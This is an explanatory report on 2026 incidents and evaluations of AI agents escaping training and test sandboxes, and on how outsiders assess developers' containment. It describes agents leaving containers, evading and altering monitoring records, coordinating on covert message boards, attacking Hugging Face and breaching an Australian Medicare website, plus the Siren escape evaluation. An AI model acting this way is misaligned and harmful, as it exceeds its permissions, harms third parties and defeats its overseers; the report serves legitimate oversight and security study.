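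So the repairs had not been enough to contain the model, but detection was much faster. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs had taken more than 11 days. The September alert is better evidence than the replay because the system caught a new event as it happened. But it is only one event, and no one can tell from a monitor's successes how many escapes it missed.

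The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If OpenAI's August rule for serious alerts applied, staff should have ended the run within an hour. A planned drill might have exposed the broken automatic stop before a real escape did.

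OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. Two layers are a sensible response to a misconfiguration, because an engineer would have to misconfigure both to reopen the same route.

### OpenAI's attack on its own environment

While frontier training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, look for ways out of the sandbox. Attacking one's own defences to find their weaknesses is called red-teaming. The agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, with goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. OpenAI also gave them code and configuration details. This was a hard test of the sandbox in that respect, because an agent trying to escape from a real run would usually have to discover much of this information for itself.

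OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how agents escaped from virtual machines, found routes to the internet and communicated covertly. The weaknesses involved included previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses also let agents move between systems. OpenAI says it responded by patching software, tightening network restrictions and reporting the flaws to the makers of the affected software.

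The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it created a security risk. But they had not released a new version, so a company that had installed every official update would still have been vulnerable.

OpenAI's main reassurance is that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would have detected. Detectable routes still matter because on 20 September the monitors detected the escape and the run continued for more than two hours. The reassurance therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to stop a run after an alert.

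Outsiders also can't easily judge how thorough the search was. OpenAI calls the exercise "high-compute" red-teaming, and Business Standard described a vast amount of computing power, but both descriptions are too vague to show how much was used. A reader would want to know how many agents took part, how long they worked, and whether a second round after the repairs found fewer flaws. Red-team results are most useful when they include the effort behind them, because finding nothing is stronger evidence after a week of intensive searching than after an afternoon.

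A sandbox test also depends on the attackers' skill. OpenAI tested its sandbox with the strongest models it had, but a training run is meant to produce a stronger one, so by the end the model inside the sandbox may be a better hacker than the models used to test it. OpenAI partly addresses this by reserving computing power for continuous red-teaming. According to its statement in ETV Bharat, the results also form part of its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular activity is safe enough to proceed. To make such a case convincing, OpenAI should state how much stronger the model could become before the tests need to be repeated.

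A developer that relies on its own agents must also decide how far to trust them. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the July attack, because one of the AI agents helping them analyse the evidence had taken part in the attack. They don't believe the agent deceived them, but they couldn't confirm that. Planted flaws would help here too, because a red-team agent that kept quiet about weaknesses would fail to report some that the organisers knew about.

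Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw and released updated versions, which is good evidence that OpenAI's agents could find serious weaknesses in real software, but not that OpenAI closed every route the agents found. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a separate pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

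In its reassurance, OpenAI assumed that the monitors would see what agents did, but outside researchers had found a way for agents at the company to avoid monitoring. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. This could be a better check, especially if Cathedral can publish what it finds and test whether the fixes work.

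### Siren and the choice to escape

Red-teaming shows whether a capable attacker can get out of a sandbox. Siren, an evaluation Anthropic published on 24 November 2026, tests whether a model will leave a sandbox that is easy to escape.

Its researchers, Oscar O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani, built 26 sandboxes using five types of isolation, ranging from light separation to full virtual machines. Each contained a configuration error or a publicly known vulnerability that was easy to find. They gave the model a routine maintenance task, which was sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. They left bait outside the sandbox, such as a file, a login credential or a service that imitated the internet. A second sandbox, with no connection to the outside world, surrounded the whole test.

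Claude wrote and tested prompts meant to tempt the model to leave the sandbox without permitting it to. They might ask the model to search thoroughly, stress the importance of the task or set a deadline. AI judges rejected prompts that seemed unrealistic or authorised an escape. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that this produced more than 1,700 scenarios, which Anthropic ran without the safeguards of its released products.

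Anthropic measured whether the model looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox, whether it used what it found, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Anthropic calls the last category misaligned use, and it is much narrower than leaving the sandbox. The four most recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, went or looked outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

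Some reports confused the two measures. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gave 0.6% to 1.6% as the rate at which recent models tried to escape. For sandbox designers, the rate of 21% to 32% is at least as important, because a model that goes outside only to look has still crossed the boundary meant to contain it, even though it may do no harm.

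Models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when researchers gave them a description of it and six rules, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The rules included a ban on reading the host machine's files outside the workspace and an instruction to stop and report when the task needed access that the model lacked. The recent models' rate fell to about 2% or less, but Mythos 5 still left in almost a quarter of scenarios. Since every model's rate fell by at least 68%, Mythos 5 probably left in about three-quarters of scenarios or more without the rules. Giving models a tool to report a flaw also reduced the rate, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

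Mythos 5's poor result is consistent with its behavior outside the laboratory. It was responsible for most of the out-of-scope actions that AISI found and for one of Anthropic's incidents. This is some reason to think that Siren measures a real tendency.

The rates don't apply to real work, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the researchers chose sandboxes with easy flaws and prompts designed to tempt the models. The scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, so they are not independent tests. If each model attempted all 1,700 scenarios, a misuse rate of 0.6% means about ten of them, and a few related cases could change the rate noticeably.

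The models often suspected that they were being tested. The four recent models raised the possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 at 67%, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that behaved better were also more suspicious. Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion made them more careful or whether training produced both changes. It attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this training does not fully explain Mythos 5.2's result.

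According to the iXBT article, O'Rahilly said other Anthropic experiments suggested that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. If so, Siren's results would be too pessimistic. But this helps only if the model recognises that a situation is real, which Mythos 5 failed to do in Anthropic's incident.

Siren cannot show that any particular sandbox will hold, because its sandboxes were built to fail. A model that ignores an easy way out reduces the damage a flaw can cause, but the flaw remains and another model could find it. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents also states that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

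### Is hardening sandboxes a losing battle?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators of the July attack, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that developers are fighting a "losing battle" if they concentrate only on securing their test environments. She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations as the July agents, will try their hardest to find holes. They would need only one important hole that the developers had failed to close.

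*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a technical reason to take her seriously. A virtual machine shares resources with its host and also needs ways for users to see its screen and move files in and out. People long considered these connections too narrow for an agent to escape through. OpenAI's red team later found escapes from several virtual machines, which suggests that this assumption is no longer safe for the strongest models.

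Many practitioners draw a different lesson from the same incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that the Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure of containment and that security fundamentals developed over three decades still decide the outcome. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. If developers had not yet applied the basic controls properly, their failures are not evidence that those controls don't work.

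This reply is convincing for most of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI says its own case at Irregular involved an internet connection that should not have been there, not a sophisticated escape or a zero-day. Even in July, when agents did find unknown flaws, OpenAI had left them a writable server with a route to the internet. The practitioners' argument is weaker as a prediction, because they can show that better basic security would have prevented past escapes, but not that it will stop agents that are much better at finding new flaws.

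The escape on 20 September supports both sides. A misconfiguration caused it, which supports the view that developers still need to get the basics right. But the company had just spent weeks repairing its environment under intense scrutiny. If it could not keep every setting correct, relying on perfect configuration looks like the losing battle Cotra described.

Her argument understates some of the defenders' advantages. They can give their strongest models the source code, use them to search for flaws before training starts, and repair what they find. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that tools built around its cyber models had made the company far more secure than it could have become without them. He has an interest in promoting those models, but the Brotli discovery shows that the method can work. Better hacking ability therefore helps defenders as well as attackers, although a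 developer benefits only if it makes the repairs before the next model arrives.

Cotra wants developers, researchers and governments to work out how to train models that are not motivated to cheat on tests. Siren suggests how much that could help. If its misuse rates applied to real sandboxes, which Anthropic does not claim, cutting the rate from 25.8% to 1.6% would prevent as much misuse as removing about 94% of the flaws that agents find.

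But developers need containment most before they know whether such training has worked. OpenAI now accepts that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, but says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. Better-behaved models can reduce how much developers rely on a sandbox, but cannot replace it during training.

Cotra also called for minimum standards that apply to every developer. A company might hesitate to adopt strict isolation alone, partly because of the cost. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, was thinking of a company acting alone when he questioned air-gapping. A common rule would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by leaving its test environment more open than its competitors', though it would not make isolation cheaper.

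## How do outsiders assess a developer's security, and what are they allowed to see?

Outsiders can read what a developer publishes, score it against its competitors, test its models, investigate an accident on its premises or work inside the company for months. With closer access, they see more of the machines that run the tests, but the developer has more control over what they may examine and publish. None of the four agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 clearly includes testing whether its sandboxes can be escaped.

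### Published documents and RAND's security levels

Anyone can read a developer's safety policies, its incident reports and the system cards that accompany new models. These documents show what the company has promised. They are most useful as evidence when readers can compare them with someone else's records, as they could with Hugging Face's logs in July. Without a second source, readers cannot tell whether a control works or has only been described, as with the internet block that was missing from Anthropic's "offline" tests.

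The American research organisation RAND published a scale for judging a company's security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed about 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs. A company at level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

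Developers soon adopted similar ideas in their policies. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND security levels for several dangerous capabilities. Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

Those limits show why protecting weights from theft is different from containing an agent. If the weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. A stolen 40-character password would leave in a fraction of a millisecond, and an agent attacking another company may need to send little more than passwords and short commands.

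Some of RAND's other measures, such as strict access controls and attacks by outside testers, would also help contain an agent. But a company could protect the servers that store its weights very well and still run hacking tests on a poorly isolated network. Lahav is now chief executive of Irregular, and expertise in protecting weights evidently did not stop the company from accidentally leaving its test environments connected to the internet.

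### Scores in public indexes

In an index, every developer is asked the same questions, so readers can see who declined to answer. The best-known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. A panel of experts grades each company using public documents and the company's survey answers.

OpenAI's answers, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, illustrate what such a survey can collect. The institute asked whether the company had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model, and if so, who ran them and which risks they covered. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

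An expert grading OpenAI's answer in 2025 would reasonably have counted the involvement of Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, in the company's favour. But the question covered only who tested the model and left out who secured the machines. Every additional outside test creates another environment that someone has to secure, so a company could improve its answer while increasing the risk of the accidents that followed.

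Index compilers could learn more by asking narrower questions, such as when someone last tried to reach the internet from inside a supposedly offline test, how long staff took to stop the last run that broke its limits, and who outside the company confirmed the answers. Even then, a single overall grade would combine sandbox security with other factors, such as governance and published policies, and good marks for those could hide a weak test environment.

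### Tests of models and products

METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the company's servers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication.

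This API access is good for measuring what a model can do and how it behaves. If a model ignores limits in METR's tests, it may well do the same in OpenAI's. But an API returns only the model's output, so evaluators can't use it to inspect the developer's own test network. On the day METR published its evaluation, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests took administrator control of the package proxy, which METR could not have detected through an API.

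Evaluators have more freedom when a developer has released a model's weights, because they can run the model on their own machines. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with "No company involvement". For a closed model, the developer has to grant access and can attach conditions.

Testing a product can bring outsiders closer to the developer's infrastructure. In July 2025, security specialists from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

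CAISI's specialists first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. A reviewer with a checklist would probably have stopped at the first conclusion. Testing a sandbox needs the same persistence, but CAISI was checking whether a hostile outsider could break into a product, so its result does not show whether an agent could get out of OpenAI's research environment.

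### One assessment across four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

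METR wrote a private report for each company. Before METR wrote the public version, each company approved which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. Using the same method for every company makes it easier to see whether a weakness affects one developer or several.

The central concern was a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. In one exercise, a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was a malicious Claude and looking for a way to start one undetected. This tested real defences against a hostile agent, so it was much closer to testing containment than reading a policy or questioning a model through an API.

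METR relied partly on what the companies told it about other internal matters, and even honest staff can report only what they know. For example, a questionnaire sent to the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage would probably not have revealed the agents' message board.

The report also covered only February and March, although METR published it on 19 May. METR intended to repeat the exercise and lists a second round from August to October. Between the two periods, OpenAI's agents built their message boards, took over the proxy and attacked Hugging Face.

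### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation of that attack shows how much outsiders' access affects what they can learn. OpenAI originally planned to have the three investigators on its premises for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, for two days each time.

For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attack worked, but not how many other agents were involved. Before the third visit, the investigators told OpenAI that the data were incomplete. The company then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents whose records mentioned the main message board, including some transcripts from the first set.

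The investigators revised and expanded their report substantially after each return. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the investigators would have worked from less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to request each dataset because they could not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not run new experiments on the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

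#### What the agreement left out

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, and how the agents reasoned, concealed their actions and worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The question was sensible because impossible tasks clearly mattered, but it also drew attention to a cause partly outside the company.

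The agreement excluded most of what a security reviewer would want to examine: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

The agreed dates began on 26 June and so included the 27 June alert, but none of the seven questions covered why staff had let the run continue. The investigation therefore gives a good account of what the agents did in July but provides little basis for judging how OpenAI managed its environment.

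It still produced some evidence about infrastructure. The transcripts showed that agents had left their containers and altered records of their own commands. Studying behaviour closely can uncover engineering failures, but only those that an agent has exploited and that left a trace.

#### Redactions and independence

The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

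The agreement let the investigators describe its general terms. Wijk and colleagues also state at the top of their report that the text points out every OpenAI redaction that is important to their conclusions. This helps readers judge whether a redaction might change the result, even when they cannot know what it hides.

OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation when it wrote its technical report, so some of the agreement between the two accounts comes from shared work and is not separate confirmation. The investigators did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

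METR refused payment, which removed one obvious conflict of interest, but the investigators used free computing credits from OpenAI to run the OpenAI model that read most of the evidence.

#### An OpenAI model as the main reader

The investigators had six days, which was not enough time for people to read all the transcripts. If each contained three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words per minute would need 150 hours for one transcript and about 195,000 hours for 1,300, which is nearly a century of full-time work.

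The investigators gave most of this work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to check the first one's account, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

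GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attacking agents. Using another developer's model would have avoided that conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines could have kept them confidential, though the analysis might have been weaker.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) used these weaknesses to argue that the study was incomplete. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who wrote in August that the AI agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The criticism is fair, but it draws largely on limits that the investigators reported themselves, and they also checked the analysis by hand where they could.

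Wijk and colleagues think involving independent researchers early is very valuable and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". Their case for early involvement is good, because outsiders could point out gaps in the data and obtain more while OpenAI's staff were still collecting it for their inquiry. The terms of the exercise are a less attractive precedent, because another developer could cite them to justify excluding its safeguards and repairs from outside review.

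### Access to OpenAI's code

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tried a different arrangement at OpenAI, each sending one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the premises.

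Besides the flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, the researchers found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. Both are infrastructure weaknesses, and they are the best evidence so far that outsiders can find such problems when they can read the code. However, the pilot covered the monitoring system, which reports escapes but does not prevent them.

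Deeper access came with less freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than ten weeks after the work ended. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect more transparency in future.

A developer has a good reason to keep a flaw secret until it has repaired it. CNA, citing Reuters, reports that companies also worry that evaluators could take their technical secrets to competitors. Neither reason explains why nobody outside OpenAI had checked the repairs by the time the summary appeared. Evaluators could have checked them in a short second visit without telling the public how the flaws worked.

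### OpenAI's November agreements

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then published its priorities for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether teams had followed the conditions in them. It also wanted authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how agents interact with access controls, sandboxing and detection. The July attack had shown that almost exactly this kind of testing was missing.

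OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising the assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, monitoring systems and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

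In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of the four assessments. The last column of the table is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| Assessor | Subject | Planned access | What it could show about test infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Attempts to defeat controls, and gaps in detection |
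| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Escapes or forbidden communication that the run recorded |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | Little, unless the transcripts happen to contain an escape |
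| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Little directly, though its methods could improve monitoring |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. If agents had been misusing a package server, Apollo might well find out. But it would be studying what models did with the controls OpenAI had set up, and nobody has asked it to look for new vulnerabilities.

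METR's first assessment covers a reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The notes that agents left for one another in May came from training runs, so a similar assessment a few months earlier might have found them if it had examined records from the right run.

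A second METR assessment would examine OpenAI's monitors more broadly than the summer pilot did. It is the closest of the planned work to a review of infrastructure. The two organisations had agreed to it only in principle when OpenAI made the announcement, and had not settled its scope.

Work by Transluce and Goodfire bears less directly on a developer's security. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). A model could pass excellent tests of this kind and still run in an environment with an open connection.

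Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. The arrangement looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it is a weak substitute for an audit.

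The first phase therefore leaves out the sandbox test that OpenAI requested in September. As thezvi points out, it also makes no assessor mainly responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The company may add both later, and a specialist security firm would probably be better at attacking a network than four organisations that mainly study models. Until then, all four could report favourably without anyone having tested the sandbox.

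### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce says its access under its own agreement is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a broader complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, that their scopes were very narrow, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

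Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff and that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Some restrictions are easier to defend. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before giving outsiders access to sensitive systems. Transluce is taking no payment, and it can publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI still decides whether to grant those requests, but a legally required audit could remove that choice.

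The limits on access to staff and messages matter more because the worst known errors before the July attack, such as letting the run continue on 27 June, were human decisions. Model transcripts would show an assessor what the agents did that day, but to learn why nobody stopped them, the assessor would need the alert records, the messages between teams and conversations with the people involved.

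Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets management keep an accurate account out of a report when Apollo cannot see the supporting records.

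Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may hold a grievance because OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety employees, but he knew firsthand what outside investigators needed. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees cautious about what they tell an assessor.

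Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Under Transluce's terms, Wijk and colleagues could have published results from the July investigation only about the other 5%.

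## How have developers answered criticism in public?

Developers have published a great deal about what their agents did but much less about why their staff let the tests continue. OpenAI published a short notice on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August, which answered most of the questions outsiders had asked about the models. The company communicated less well with the Australian government. Its staff had documented a breach of a Medicare website by 12 August, but OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs the site until 10 September.

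### OpenAI's first answers

OpenAI (2026) published its first notice five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models, that it had reduced their usual refusals for the test, and that they had got out through an unknown flaw in a package proxy. This was a fairly full account, given that OpenAI had linked its models to the intrusion only the day before.

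OpenAI's account was also flattering to the company. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did find it, on 19 July, but by then agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days. OpenAI did not mention the message boards, or that its responders had found the same proxy compromised on 5 July. It also invited other security teams to apply for its trusted access programme and try its models.

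At a press round table two days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided questions about the incident and said the company was still investigating. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes several requests for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail about this case. She also wanted to know how AI companies use their own models internally, beyond pre-release tests. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wondered whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had rationalised its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

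On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Within a week it had brought in METR and Redwood, so Greenblatt could investigate some of his own questions.

OpenAI's next update, on 28 July, was seven bullet points long. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared it with the 23-page report that Hugging Face had just published. OpenAI did add new details, naming Artifactory as the vulnerable proxy, which Hugging Face had not done, and saying that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack.

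Two statements in the update were accurate but incomplete, and they made the problem look smaller than it was. OpenAI said no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. But in its August report, it revealed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own proxy on 19 July. The company also said on 28 July that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. The next day, staff found and shut down another version from that model's family.

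### What the August report answered

OpenAI staff first described the message boards publicly at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and traced the activity back to May. Willison noticed the speakers' reference to a training run and wondered whether they meant an evaluation. Three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that the first messages had come from training runs.

The technical report, an explanatory post and the study by Wijk and colleagues appeared together 36 days after the first notice. The table compares the critics' main questions with what the three documents disclosed.

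| Question | Who raised it | Answer by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Did the two models work together? | Greenblatt | Yes. Agents running on both used the same message board and took part in the attack |
| Did a top-level agent know about the hacking? | Schulman | Separate runs had found one another, and some agents took on coordinating roles |
| How did the agents justify it? | Schulman | Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued in order to solve their task |
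| Will OpenAI release a detailed transcript? | Schulman | The public got extracts; the outside investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts |
| When did OpenAI realise its models were responsible? | Forlini | 20 July |
| Why did the company's internal controls fail? | Forlini | OpenAI explained the technical causes but was still reviewing how its staff had responded |
| How do AI companies use their models internally? | Toner | Mostly unanswered, apart from some information about monitoring |

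Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it had given the agents. The company did not reply when Fortune asked about it. The prompt's wording matters because Anthropic later found in experiments that clearly stating what was off limits could change what a model did. Without the prompt, readers can't tell how much OpenAI might have prevented by adding a sentence or two to it.

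She also complained about the absence of the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. This was only partly fair, since OpenAI quoted several messages from the July board in its post of the same day.

The larger gap in OpenAI's public response concerned people's decisions to let a run continue on 27 June and to restart testing on 7 July. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to signs of misbehaviour in training and tests. It would have to explain both decisions in that review.

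OpenAI also did not answer a question from Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards, and the columnist thought the model behind the attack seemed to have reached that level. His case was plausible but incomplete, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" against many well-defended systems. In its August post, OpenAI said only that Astra-class models could have Critical capability. It had stopped all training and use of the attacking model on 25 July, so a formal rating might have changed little in practice. But a rating would have shown outsiders whether OpenAI applies its thresholds to models it never intends to sell.

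### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI model was working on a question about government spending per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline that Information Age compiled from nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament in November, shows that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia, in the early morning of 19 June Australian time.

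The model ran commands on the server, took internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files there, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's agents also retrieved information from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the health institute, though some of that material appears to have been public.

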